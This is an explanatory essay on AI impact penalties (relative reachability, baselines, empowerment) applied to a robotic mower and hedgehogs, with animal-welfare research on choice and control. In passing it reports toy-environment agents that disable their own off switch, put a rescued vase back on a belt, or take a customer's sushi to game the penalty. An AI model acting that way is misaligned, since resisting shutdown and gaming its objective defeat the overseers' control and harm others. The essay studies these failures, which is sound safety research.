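# Empowerment and attainable utility as measures of an animal's options in AI impact penalties

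## Impact penalties and animals that cannot state their goals

An impact penalty is subtracted from an AI agent's reward when the agent causes changes beyond its task. It is a proposed remedy for side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room. Many side effects affect others, and one way to measure these is to estimate how much the agent has reduced what those others can do. Designers can check the estimate for people by asking them, but animals can't answer, so the estimate for them has to be based on something else.

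AI research offers two candidate measures of an animal's options. Empowerment is, roughly, a count of the distinguishable futures an animal could bring about by its own actions. Attainable utility is a score for how well the animal could achieve various goals from its current situation, whether or not it has those goals. Neither began as a measure of animal welfare, and it is far from obvious that either tracks what matters to an animal.

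### The formula

A small example illustrates most of the definitions. A lawn is divided into a grid of seven by seven squares. A robotic mower takes up one square, moves one square per time step and earns a point for each square of long grass it cuts. A hedgehog takes up another square and, at each step, can stay put or move one square north, south, east or west. Its nest is under a hedge along one edge of the lawn, and a gap in the fence on the opposite edge leads to the next garden.

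Researchers usually describe such a situation as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next moment depends only on the present one and on what the agent does. The *state* is a full description of the world at one time step, including where the mower and the hedgehog are and which grass is still long. An *action* is what the agent does in that step. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The *reward* is the number the agent receives for taking an action in a state. A *value function* gives the total reward an agent following some policy can expect from a state onwards, with later rewards usually counting for a little less.

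Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at time $t$ as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that the action leads to, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the *baseline* state against which the designer measures the agent's effect. The function $d$ measures the distance between the two states, and the weight $\beta$ sets how heavily to penalize that distance.

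Suppose the hedgehog is in the mower's path, a detour loses the mower two points, and running the animal over counts as a deviation of 0.8. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty for running it over is 0.8 points, less than the detour loses, so the mower drives on. With $\beta = 10$, the penalty is 8 points and the mower goes around. With $\beta = 1000$, even a deviation of 0.01, perhaps from the hedgehog pausing while the mower passes, brings a penalty of 10 points, and the best policy may be never to leave the charging dock.

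There is no theory for choosing the weight of an impact penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty in each of their test environments and kept the one that worked best. They could tell which worked best because they had written a separate performance score, hidden from the agent, that measured what they really wanted. To choose a weight this way for a hedgehog, someone would first have to know what the score should measure.

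### Three baselines

The obvious baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. It works as long as only the agent changes the world. But a hedgehog also changes it, irreversibly, when it eats a beetle. A penalty measured against the starting state counts that change too, so the mower can get a higher reward by stopping the hedgehog from eating. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, and they produced it in a toy restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent only had to walk to a goal square, and it could do that just as quickly without touching the belt. Under two of the three penalties they tried with this baseline, the agent took the sushi away.

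The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing from the start. The hedgehog would have eaten the beetle anyway, so the mower is not penalized for the meal. This baseline causes trouble when the task is to prevent something. In another toy environment, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With many versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, a behavior called offsetting. It did this because the vase would have been broken if the agent had done nothing, so every further step with an intact vase was penalized. Similarly, suppose a garden machine earns a reward for dragging away a loose net that would have caught the hedgehog. If the penalty counts changes in either direction, the machine is penalized for as long as the hedgehog stays free, so it does better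 by bringing back the net.

The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had behaved as it did up to the previous step and then done nothing for one step. The penalty counts each change once, when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by later undoing a good deed. However, a one-step comparison misses delayed harm. If a mower blocks the way to a hedgehog's nest at midnight, the effect on the hedgehog doesn't appear until it heads home at dawn. Krakovna and colleagues therefore also run both worlds forward with the agent idle and compare them at every later step.

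Stepwise inaction performed best of the three in their experiments, but it depends heavily on what "doing nothing" means. In their example of a car on a winding road, a driver who does nothing crashes, so spilling coffee in the car carries no penalty relative to that baseline. A mower on a slope raises the same difficulty. If switching it off lets it roll into the hedgehog, the collision is part of the baseline and isn't penalized.

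### Whose options

That leaves the measure $d$. A simple choice is to ask whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, but this hits its maximum at the first irreversible act, so that breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* instead. Let $R(x; y)$ be how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$: 1 if it is already there, less the more steps it needs, 0 if it can never arrive. The penalty is then the average loss of reachability over all states in the set $S$:

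$$d(s_t;\, s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Because of the $\max$, the penalty counts only losses. One argument for counting gains too comes from a test in which the agent could disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents with a loss-only penalty disabled the switch, while those with a two-sided penalty left it alone. However, a two-sided penalty also discourages improvements. It would penalize a mower for opening a new way into the garden for the hedgehog.

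This formula measures only what the *agent* can still reach. It counts a dead hedgehog, since no policy gets the mower back to a state with a live one, but it handles harms poorly when the agent could reverse them and the animal could not. Suppose the mower can open and close the gap in the fence by radio. If it closes the gap, it loses almost nothing, because it can reopen the gap a moment later, but the hedgehog loses access to the neighbouring garden. To count that loss, the penalty must include the hedgehog's options, meaning the outcomes the animal could bring about by its own actions, whether or not it ever does.

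The argument for counting options rests largely on the fact that designers don't know exactly what everyone in the agent's surroundings wants. If they did, they could write it into the reward. They can still reason that most goals are easier to reach for somebody who is free to move, unhurt, and not shut in. Counting options also avoids the need to list every possible harm, since such a list would be long and still have gaps. The weakness is that being able to do things is not the same as being well off, although the two often go together.

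The weak point is tolerable with people because they can convey what matters to them in other ways. Krakovna and colleagues note that designers could combine a penalty with human oversight, and could use human feedback to weight some states above others. The owner of a vase can say that the vase matters and the dust on it doesn't. A hedgehog can't give instructions or complain, and people may not even learn that it is injured. Hedgehogs are elusive even when they are hurt and in pain, and Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, assume that some hedgehogs injured by robotic mowers die without anyone finding them. People can speak for hedgehogs, but the machine is then given those people's idea of a hedgehog's interests.

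### What mowers do to hedgehogs

The example describes a real problem. European hedgehogs are declining in several western European countries, and they forage on lawns at night, when many owners find it convenient to let the mower run.

In 2020 Rasmussen and colleagues drove 18 models of robotic mower into dead hedgehogs. They tested each model on carcasses from four weight classes in three positions, for a total of 216 tests. Every model had to touch a hedgehog to detect it, including those with ultrasonic sensors or camera vision, and none detected the juveniles under 200 grams. Some models consistently nudged the carcass, turned and drove off, while others ran over it, causing injuries that ranged from small puncture wounds to severed legs and, once, a partial decapitation.

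A second round of tests in 2023, with 19 models, produced one apparent exception. In *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) saw a mower turn away without touching the carcass, but the same machine failed to detect it when they repeated the test. They suspect the mower had reacted to something larger in the background, such as their camera. Newer machines may well do better. In a committee debate in June 2026, the Greens described European manufacturers as already far along with hedgehog detection, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Umwelt, Klimaschutz, Naturschutz und nukleare Sicherheit* (2026).

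A mower that detects a hedgehog only by hitting it cannot take that hedgehog's options into account beforehand. An impact penalty would have to be applied earlier, while the mower learns its policy in simulation, or rely on a forecast of where hedgehogs are likely to be at a given hour.

Carcasses don't react, so Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) also tested live hedgehogs in *Facing Danger*. They took 50 from a Danish rehabilitation centre (35 juveniles and 15 adults, all ready for release) and drove a bladeless mower at each one twice, once with headlights and once without. The mower started 5.75 metres away and approached at 38 centimetres a second. Staff stopped it half a metre from the animal, or a full metre for the first ten animals, so a hedgehog had about 14 seconds to react. The researchers scored its behaviour just before the stop, on a scale from looking around (bold)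 to curling up (shy).

The hedgehogs mostly stayed where they were. In 43 of the 100 encounters, the animal stood with its head tucked in. In about 20 it faced the mower, and in roughly as many it stood with its snout to the side or its rump to the machine. It ran away in 15 and curled up in one. The handler had set every hedgehog down with its head tucked in, so in many of those 43 encounters the animal may simply not have moved. Because the mower never reached the animals, the trial doesn't show how many would have curled up on contact.

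Adults reacted more shyly than juveniles (p = 0.0002), and the hedgehogs overall reacted more shyly at the second encounter than at the first (p = 0.021). The headlights made no detectable difference. Rasmussen and colleagues think the hedgehogs may have learned from the first encounter to be wary of the machine, which would benefit them. However, the second test immediately followed the first and involved more handling, and increasing stress would produce much the same scores.

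These results suggest that a hedgehog's wishes are hard to infer from its behaviour. A hedgehog that stands still may be frightened or undecided, or may have noticed nothing. Standing still also does not show that it had no alternative, since it could have run, as others did.

Public authorities have so far relied on rules about when mowers may run. A number of German districts forbid robotic mowing at night. In Helmstedt, the ban starts half an hour before sunset, under Landkreis Helmstedt's *Allgemeinverfügung zum Verbot des nächtlichen Betriebes von Mährobotern* (2026). Kassel followed in July, according to ntv's *Schutz für Igel* (2026). In June, however, the environment committee of the Deutscher Bundestag recommended that parliament reject a nationwide rule limiting robotic mowing to daylight. The cantonal government of Bern in Switzerland also opposes a night ban, partly because it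 lacks the staff to enforce one. The cantonal parliament had not yet decided when Tierwelt's *Mähroboter und Igel* (2026) reported on the matter in November.

A night ban is sensible and requires no theory of what hedgehogs want. But somebody had to know that hedgehogs are out at night, and the ban doesn't help animals that use the lawn by day. An impact penalty is attractive because it might cover the cases nobody thought to write a rule for.

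### The test for a proxy

Empowerment and attainable utility are both proxies for something no one can measure directly. Either number should fall relative to the baseline when the agent makes the animal worse off, and only then. A hedgehog can do less asleep than awake, but it would have gone to sleep without the mower, so its sleep does not count as a fall.

A proxy can miss a harm that takes time to appear. Rasmussen and colleagues point out that even a small puncture wound can become infected and kill if left untreated. For the first hour, the wounded hedgehog may walk, feed and reach its nest much as before, and a proxy that covers only that hour will barely change. A proxy can also miss harm when one option replaces another. Krakovna and colleagues observe that empowerment can stay the same when an agent destroys one reachable outcome and adds another, so a mower might shut a hedgehog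 out of its feeding ground, open up an equally large stretch of gravel, and incur no penalty.

The penalty can also fail in the opposite way, by penalizing a harmless action. At noon the hedgehog is asleep under the hedge. A mower crossing the lawn blocks squares that the animal could in principle walk to, so a naive count of its options goes down, even though the hedgehog is no worse off and this is when we want the mower to run. With a large enough $\beta$, such a penalty would keep the mower in its dock day and night.

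Applying the test requires some judgment of the animal's welfare that is independent of the proxy. The collision tests provide part of that judgment, since a severed leg is clearly worse than a nudge. They are less helpful for assessing the nudge itself, which leaves no mark but may frighten the animal. The nudge may also teach the animal to avoid mowers, so the correct value could fall for an evening and then rise for the rest of the summer.

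## What counts as an option for an animal, and whether having options is good for it

A designer who wants a mower to preserve a hedgehog's options must first decide what counts as an option. Four properties of an outcome are easy to confuse. An outcome is *possible* if the world allows it, whoever causes it. It is *achievable* if the hedgehog could bring it about by its own actions, *foreseeable* if the hedgehog can perceive it and predict which action will lead to it, and *wanted* if the hedgehog has some motivation to pursue it.

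A person could put a hedgehog on the roof of the garden shed, but the hedgehog couldn't get there by itself, so being on the roof is possible but not achievable for it. Being in the next garden is achievable, because the hedgehog can walk through the gap in the fence. If a neighbour cut a second gap yesterday, in a corner the hedgehog has never visited, leaving through that gap is also achievable, but the hedgehog can't foresee it. Sitting in the middle of the patio at noon is both achievable and foreseeable but, as far as anyone knows, doesn't interest a hedgehog.

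For the purposes of an impact penalty, an option is any outcome the animal can achieve, whether or not the animal foresees or wants it. Welfare scientists usually mean something narrower. Englund and Cronin (2023), in *Choice, control, and animal welfare*, define *choice* as selecting from more than one alternative and *control* as the ability to produce desired results predictably. Control therefore covers only outcomes that are achievable, foreseeable and wanted. Littlewood, Heslop and Cobb (2023), in *The agency domain and behavioral interactions*, use *control* in much the same way and add that an animal can exercise it by doing nothing, as when it ignores a toy. They also stress that what an environment offers an animal depends on how the animal perceives it. An animal may not treat a gap in a fence as a way out if the gap smells strongly of dog.

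Psychologists have an exact test for part of this. They compare the probability of an outcome when the animal performs some act with its probability when the animal doesn't. According to Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, an animal can control the outcome if, for some act,

$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{act}) \neq P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no act})$$

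and cannot control it if the two are equal for everything it might do. Suppose a flap covers the gap in the fence. If the flap opens on eight nights out of ten when the hedgehog pushes it, and never otherwise, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0. If a timer opens the flap on half of all nights, both probabilities are 0.5. The way is then often open, but the hedgehog has no control over whether it is.

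*Agency* is a looser term. Littlewood and colleagues define it as an animal's capacity for voluntary, self-generated behaviour directed at goals it is motivated to pursue. Englund and Cronin reserve it for engagement, such as developing skills or gathering information, that goes beyond immediate needs. A hedgehog walking towards a beetle to eat it exercises agency under the first definition but probably not the second.

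*Animal agency, animal awareness and animal welfare* (Špinka, 2019) distinguishes four levels of agency. At the passive or reactive level, an animal does nothing or only reacts, like a jellyfish that dives when the water gets rough. At the action-driven level, it pursues what is desirable now, such as food or shelter. At the competence-building level, it explores or plays, gaining skills and information for later. At the aspirational level, it pursues long-term goals by planning and by reflecting on its own life, though there is little evidence so far that animals other than humans do much of this.

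These levels affect how much losing options harms an animal. Suppose the mower keeps a well-fed hedgehog out of a corner of the lawn that has no food in it. The hedgehog loses nothing it wants tonight. But it also doesn't learn what is in the corner, and it may need to know that in a dry August, when its usual places have no worms.

### The argument and its gap

The welfare case for counting options has a simple form:

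1. Animals benefit from having control over what happens to them.
2. An animal can have control only if it has options.
3. So taking options away from an animal harms it.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. The premises imply that an animal with no options has no control, and so that taking its last option harms it, but they imply nothing about an animal that goes from forty options to thirty-nine. To justify a penalty that grows with every lost option, a designer has to add the premise that each option contributes some control, and say roughly how much. Most of the evidence concerns the first premise, and the best of it comes from cases where an animal has either one effective action or none.

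### Identical shocks, with and without control

In the 1960s the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave electric shocks to two groups of dogs. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel. The experimenters *yoked* each dog in the second group to one in the first, so that their shocks started and stopped together but only the first dog could end them. A third group received no shocks. Later the dogs had to jump a low barrier to escape a shock. The dogs that had been able to end their shocks learned this as well as the unshocked dogs did, but the yoked dogs failed to learn it. Seligman and Maier called the effect learned helplessness.

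Jay Weiss of Rockefeller University used the same idea to study physical illness. Two rats received the same shocks to the tail, but only one could switch them off, by turning a wheel. Weiss (1972) concluded in *Psychological Factors in Stress and Disease* that psychological factors were the main cause of the rats' stomach ulcers. According to Macmillan's textbook summary, *Health consequences of a loss of control*, the rat with the working wheel was no more likely to develop ulcers than a rat that got no shocks.

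The design is useful because the partners receive physically identical shocks, so any difference between them must come from control. It also helps settle what to count as an option. Both rats can make the same movements, but only one can end a shock. Counting movements would therefore treat the two as equally well off, but counting the outcomes each can achieve would not.

The effect turns up in very different animals. Batsching, Wolf and Heisenberg (2016), in *Inescapable Stress Changes Walking Behavior in Flies*, put two flies in separate dark chambers and shocked both whenever one of them, the "master", stopped walking for more than a second. Afterwards the yoked flies, which had no control over the shocks, walked more slowly than the masters and took longer to leave the chamber towards the light. This could be evidence that control matters to the welfare of flies, or a reason not to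 treat passivity as proof of suffering, and we can't determine which from this experiment.

Maier and Seligman have since reversed their explanation. They originally held that an animal becomes passive because it learns that nothing it does makes a difference. In their revised account, written with Michael Baratta, prolonged shock is enough to cause passivity, because it strongly activates serotonin-producing cells in the brainstem. When an animal has control, circuits in its prefrontal cortex detect it and reduce that response, so learning that it has control protects the animal.

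The evidence comes from experiments in which some rats could stop shocks by turning a wheel. When experimenters silenced the relevant part of the prefrontal cortex, these rats still turned the wheel as well as ever, but they later behaved like rats that had had no control. Activating the same region in rats whose wheels did nothing protected them from the later effects of the shocks. Without any such intervention, female rats learned to stop the shocks as efficiently as males but got no protection from doing so, apparently because they turned the wheel out of habit, using a brain system that does not track whether an act causes its result. Almost all the earlier work had used males.

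These results are a problem for measures that only count achievable outcomes. The females and males had the same option but differed in whether the brain registered it as control, which is closer to the question of what an animal can foresee. The drugged rats had no real control and benefited anyway, so even a perfect measure of an animal's options would not measure how protected it is.

Control over a stressor does not protect an animal from all of its effects. Baratta and colleagues report that stress hormones rise just as much, and for just as long, in rats that can stop shocks as in rats that can't. Both groups also lose some of their taste for sugar water and run less in their wheels. But Englund and Cronin describe an experiment with monkeys in which a lever that stopped an unpleasant noise did keep cortisol, a stress hormone, down. Some activities also protect animals without giving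 them any control. Weiss, Pohorecky and Salman (1976), in *Attenuation of gastric lesions by psychological aspect of aggression in rats*, found that rats that fought each other during shocks had fewer stomach lesions than rats that received the same shocks alone, even when a barrier kept the fighters from touching.

The first premise holds in a limited form. Many animals avoid some of the after-effects of a bad experience when they can stop it and register that they can. This benefit can also last. In young male rats, one experience of stoppable shock protected against the effects of unstoppable shock eight weeks later. But these animals had a single option that mattered enormously to them, whereas a hedgehog on a lawn has many options that each matter a little.

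### Open doors in zoos

Zoo studies come closer to the hedgehog's situation, because the animals in them gain or lose one option among several and receive no shocks. *Enclosure choice and well-being in giant pandas* (Owen, Swaisgood and colleagues, 2005) compared four pandas when they were confined to their exhibits and when they could move freely between the exhibit and a bedroom area that visitors couldn't see. When they had the choice, the pandas showed fewer signs of agitation and had less cortisol in their urine. According to the British Psychological Society's *Choice and control for animals in captivity*, they showed these improvements even when they chose to stay outside.

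Ross reported a similar result for a pair of sibling polar bears in *Issues of choice and control in the behaviour* (2006). When the bears had access to their indoor dens, they played together more and showed less stereotyped behaviour (repetitive movements such as pacing). Englund and Cronin add that the bears spent only 2% more of their time in the dens when they had access, and infer that the benefit came from having the choice rather than from the dens.

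That may well be right, but six animals are not many, and an open door lets in sounds and smells as well as adding a choice. Also, 2% of a day is nearly half an hour, and an animal may come back calmer from even a short time out of public view.

Kurtycz, Wagner and Ross (2014), in *The choice to access outdoor areas affects the behavior of great apes*, tried to isolate the effect of having a choice by comparing chimpanzees and gorillas with and without access to an outdoor area, using only sessions in which the apes stayed indoors. With access, the chimpanzees were more social (p = 0.006) and less often inactive (p = 0.029). They also showed more self-directed behaviour (p = 0.014), a category that includes scratching, which often indicates anxiety in primates. The gorillas with access were more inactive (p = 0.002), handled objects less and ate less.

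Englund and Cronin cite this study as evidence of more positive feelings in both species, and Case Western Reserve University's *How can animals in captivity live better?* reports that the apes showed less anxiety. The results look more mixed than that, especially for the gorillas. The study also has a selection problem, since the apes that stay indoors when the door is open are mostly those that want to be there.

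Laboratory tests of preference are better controlled. Englund and Cronin describe capuchin monkeys that could choose between an icon that let them decide the order of their tasks and one that had a computer decide. The monkeys preferred to decide, even when the computer's order copied one they had chosen earlier. In another experiment, two icons gave equal rewards overall but carried different risks, and whichever icon the monkey ignored shrank until it vanished. The monkeys occasionally picked the icon they liked less, which kept it on the screen.

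An animal can prefer having a choice without valuing choice for its own sake. Browning and Veit (2025), in *Animal Welfare, Agency, and Animal–Computer Interaction*, discuss animals that work for food when the same food is freely available, and grant that some may simply be bored or following an instinct. They think control still explains part of the results in the better-controlled experiments. The capuchins that kept the second icon available may have done so in case it later gave better rewards, which is a sensible reason to want options but doesn't show that they enjoy choosing itself.

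In a study of captive mink, animals with both a nest box and a swimming bath spent 300% more time in the nest box. Yet they worked much harder to reach the bath, and their cortisol rose when they lost access to the bath but not when they lost access to the nest box. Counting options would treat the two losses as equal, and weighting each option by how much the animal uses it would rank losing the nest box as worse, so both methods get the comparison wrong.

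### When more options don't help

The second premise, that control requires options, is close to true by definition, but having options does not guarantee control. A pig gains nothing by choosing between two doors into the same bare pen. A yoked rat can turn its wheel or leave it alone, but the shock stops at the same moment either way. A choice between bad outcomes also has little value, as when a hedgehog is caught between a mower and a busy road.

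New options can also be unpleasant in themselves. Webber, Cobb and Coe (2022), in *Welfare Through Competence*, report that many designers who built interactive devices to improve animals' lives found that the animals were uninterested in the devices, feared them or destroyed them. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a challenge far beyond an animal's competence can cause frustration or anxiety. Some heifers choose the same food every time over a varied diet, and these heifers also tend to be warier of new objects, according to Veissier, Lesimple and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking environmental enrichment as providing opportunities to acquire information*. Too many choices can lead people to worse results, but Englund and Cronin say it is unclear whether this happens to other animals. They also regard it as an open question whether each additional alternative is worth less to an animal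 than the one before, as economic theory would suggest.

An animal may also harm itself by using an option. Browning and Veit give the example of animals that overeat unhealthy food when they can choose it. Similarly, a garden pond with steep sides adds a place that a hedgehog can reach, but the hedgehog may drown there.

Options can still be valuable to an animal, but an agent could give a hedgehog more of them and leave it worse off. The agent could also help the hedgehog by fencing off a pond where it might drown, and a penalty on lost options would discourage this because the fence removes options.

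### Whether freedom matters in itself

Some philosophers think freedom is good for an animal even if it doesn't make the animal feel or function better. Dale Jamieson asks readers to imagine an animal whose quality of life would be at least as good in a zoo as in the wild, and whose captivity nobody gains from. He thinks most people would still say it is morally better for the animal to be free.

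If Jamieson is right, a hedgehog loses something whenever the mower closes the gap in the fence, even if it is content on the lawn. But Browning and Veit object in *Freedom and Animal Welfare* (2021) that people may value an animal's freedom for reasons unrelated to the animal's own good, such as awe at wild nature or a belief that humans shouldn't interfere. They take welfare to consist of an animal's feelings. On that view, freedom can help an animal by letting it get what it enjoys and avoid what hurts it, or because exercising control feels good in itself. We would then need to investigate which animals benefit, and how much, rather than rely on intuition.

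Alasdair Cochrane gives another reason to doubt that having options is good for an animal. Humans have an interest in ultimate control over their lives, Cochrane argues, because they can form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life. Most other animals can't, so they have no such interest. This seems right about hedgehogs, but confinement can still be bad for them, since an animal that has no concept of freedom can panic in a trap.

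Browning and Veit also question how free wild animals are. They quote the zoo biologist Heini Hediger, who observed that wild animals keep to territories and follow the same tracks between the same few important places, often at the same hours. A large range may only be the area an animal needs to find enough food. This is a reason not to value every square of lawn equally. But some wide-ranging carnivores develop stereotyped behaviour in zoos that meet their other needs, which suggests that space itself matters for them.

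Someone who accepts that only feelings count can still argue that unused options are good for an animal. The pandas seem to have been calmer with the door open even when they stayed where they were, and a hedgehog may feed more calmly if it knows of a hole under the hedge. But this argument covers only options the animal knows about. If someone closes the gap the neighbour cut yesterday before the hedgehog finds it, the hedgehog will feel no different.

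An option may also be worth keeping open simply because the animal may need it later. A hedgehog might never use the new gap in a wet summer but depend on it in a dry one. This reason applies even to options the animal has not yet discovered, provided it could discover them in time, and it doesn't assume that choice is pleasant or that freedom is valuable in itself. It does require a forecast of what the hedgehog will want, or at least an estimate of what it could do over a long enough period.

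## Empowerment as a measure of what an animal can bring about

Empowerment estimates what an animal could do over a fixed period, without requiring a forecast of what the animal will want. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as something any creature could usefully try to increase, whatever its body and way of life. Their examples include a predator that can hunt better because it has better senses and limbs, and a high-ranking chimpanzee that has a wider choice of mates.

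They intended empowerment to guide the creature's own behaviour, but it can also guide someone else's. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed that a robot could protect a person by looking after that person's empowerment. The formula doesn't refer to people, so a designer can apply it to a hedgehog instead.

### Mutual information and channel capacity

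Take again the flap in the fence that opens on eight nights out of ten when the hedgehog pushes it, and never otherwise. Suppose the hedgehog pushes on half of all nights, at random, so that the flap opens on 40% of nights. Someone who knows only this is unsure whether it opened last night. *Entropy* measures such uncertainty in bits, with 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

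For the flap this is 0.97 bits. Now tell the person whether the hedgehog pushed. If it didn't, the flap stayed shut and no uncertainty remains. If it did, the odds are 80 to 20, which leaves 0.72 bits. The average over both kinds of night is 0.36 bits, so knowing what the hedgehog did removes 0.61 bits of uncertainty. That difference is the *mutual information* between the act $X$ and the outcome $Y$:

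$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, interprets the two terms as variety and control. The first is large when many different outcomes are possible, and subtracting the second removes the variety that the animal's actions don't determine. For the flap on a timer, which opens on half of all nights whatever the hedgehog does, the variety is 1 bit but the mutual information is 0. This agrees with the psychologists' test for control, and mutual information also measures the degree of control.

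Mutual information also depends on how often the animal acts. If the hedgehog never pushes, the mutual information is zero even though the flap works. *Channel capacity* avoids this by taking the highest value over all the probabilities with which the animal might choose its acts:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

The term "capacity" comes from communication theory, where it means the most information a noisy line can carry. The flap's capacity is 0.62 bits, which a hedgehog would reach by pushing it on 44% of nights.

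Klyubin and colleagues treat the world as such a line. The animal sends a signal by acting and receives it by sensing what happens. Its *n-step empowerment* in state $s$ is

$$E_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\; O_n \mid s)$$

where $A_1,\dots,A_n$ are its next $n$ actions and $O_n$ is what it senses after the last one. A creature with a hundred actions that all feel the same afterwards has zero empowerment. One that can reliably force the world into either of two states it can tell apart has 1 bit. When every sequence of actions has exactly one result, empowerment is simply the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, show. Results count only if the animal can perceive the difference, so a box that it can push but not perceive adds nothing.

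### Why the maximum matters

Assuming that the animal picks every action equally often would be easier, but it can understate the animal's options. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 have the same effect and one has a different effect. With equal probabilities, the mutual information is only 0.08 bits, because the agent rarely picks the one action that differs. The capacity is 1 bit, because the agent can choose between two results. If a hedgehog in a pen has 99 ways of scrabbling at the walls and one way out, a penalty based on equal probabilities would be very small when a mower blocks the exit.

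The usual way to find the best probabilities is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972. It starts by giving every action sequence $a_i$ the same probability $q_i$. It then scores each sequence by how much its results stand out from those of the whole mixture:

$$d_i = \sum_o p(o \mid a_i)\,\log_2 \frac{p(o \mid a_i)}{\sum_j q_j\, p(o \mid a_j)}$$

The algorithm multiplies each probability by $2^{d_i}$, rescales them to add up to 1, and repeats. The average score is the current estimate of the capacity, and the algorithm stops when the estimate settles.

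In the pen, the way out accounts for 1% of the results at first, so its score is $\log_2 100$ and the algorithm multiplies its probability by 100, from 0.01 to 1. The combined probability of the other 99 actions also grows, from 0.99 to 1. After rescaling, the hedgehog leaves half the time and scrabbles half the time. This is the maximum, found in a single round, though noisy results usually take more. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), which still uses this algorithm, notes that the problem is concave, so the search can't get stuck on a lower peak.

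Equal probabilities also give a misleading result when many sequences end in a trap. Jung and colleagues give an example with two actions and a state that the agent can never leave. From another state the agent can still choose between two results after five steps, but most of the 32 possible sequences lead into the trap. The agent's options are equivalent to 1.14 results when calculated with equal probabilities, and 2 when calculated as capacity. The higher number correctly measures what the agent could do, but it may be too high for an animal. For a hedgehog on the rim of a steep-sided pond, every safe path counts fully, however likely the hedgehog is to fall in.

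### The penalty

The *empowerment-loss penalty* compares the animal's empowerment in the state $s_t$ that the agent has produced with its empowerment in the baseline state $s'_t$, and counts only a fall:

$$d(s_t;\, s'_t) = \max\big(E_n(s'_t) - E_n(s_t),\; 0\big)$$

Earlier papers contain similar ideas. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) suggests minimizing the destructive part of empowerment, and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) considers penalizing a fall in empowerment relative to a baseline. But both proposals measure the agent's own empowerment, so they would barely penalize the mower for shutting the gap in the fence by radio.

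Rewarding the mower for raising the hedgehog's empowerment would be a mistake, because it would encourage the mower to interfere. A hedgehog in its nest at the edge of the lawn can reach fewer squares than one in the middle, so the mower would earn more reward by keeping it from going home. A penalty measured against inaction avoids this, since the hedgehog would have gone home if the mower had done nothing.

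The designer also has to assume something about what the mower does during the $n$ steps. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) fixes the robot's policy and averages over its possible actions. Under this calculation, an erratic mower can lower the hedgehog's empowerment without touching it, because the hedgehog's chosen path no longer determines where it ends up.

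### Working the example

Suppose that the hedgehog's five actions always succeed and that it senses which square it is in. In $n$ steps it can reach any square at most $n$ moves away. That includes its own square, 4 squares one move away, 8 squares two moves away, and so on, for a total of

$$1 + 4(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = 2n^2 + 2n + 1$$

With $n = 5$ this comes to 61 squares, or $\log_2 61 \approx 5.93$ bits. The hedgehog can reach only 45 squares from the middle of the seven-by-seven lawn, so the following figures assume a larger lawn with no obstacles.

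| Situation | Distinguishable results | Empowerment (bits) | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open lawn | 61 | 5.93 | 0 |
| Mower parked on the next square | 58 | 5.86 | 0.07 |
| In a pen of 13 squares | 13 | 3.70 | 2.23 |
| Dead | 1 | 0 | 5.93 |

The hedgehog can no longer reach the square where the mower is parked or the two farthest squares directly behind the mower, because going around takes too many steps. The pen is small enough for the hedgehog to reach any part of it in five steps.

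The argument for counting options lacked a premise about how much each option is worth, and taking the logarithm of their number supplies one. An animal that goes from forty options to thirty-nine loses 0.04 bits, while one that goes from two to one loses a whole bit. This is at least plausible, since an animal that loses its last alternative loses all control. But the logarithm comes from communication theory, and no study of hedgehogs supports using it to value their options.

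### Death and confinement

Assigning zero empowerment to a dead animal is a convention. Klyubin and colleagues suggest in a footnote that once a predator has eaten the agent, all its actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero bits. Salge and colleagues also equate the loss of all empowerment with death. A living hedgehog too tangled in a net to move also scores zero, so under this convention the penalty is the same whether the machine traps the animal or kills it.

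In the table, the hedgehog loses only 2.7 times as much empowerment by dying as by being penned in. A mower minimizing that loss would therefore take a one-in-three risk of killing the hedgehog rather than certainly pen it in, because the expected loss is 1.98 bits instead of 2.23. The risk is perhaps justified if the hedgehog would otherwise spend its life confined to 13 squares, but surely not if it would spend only a night there.

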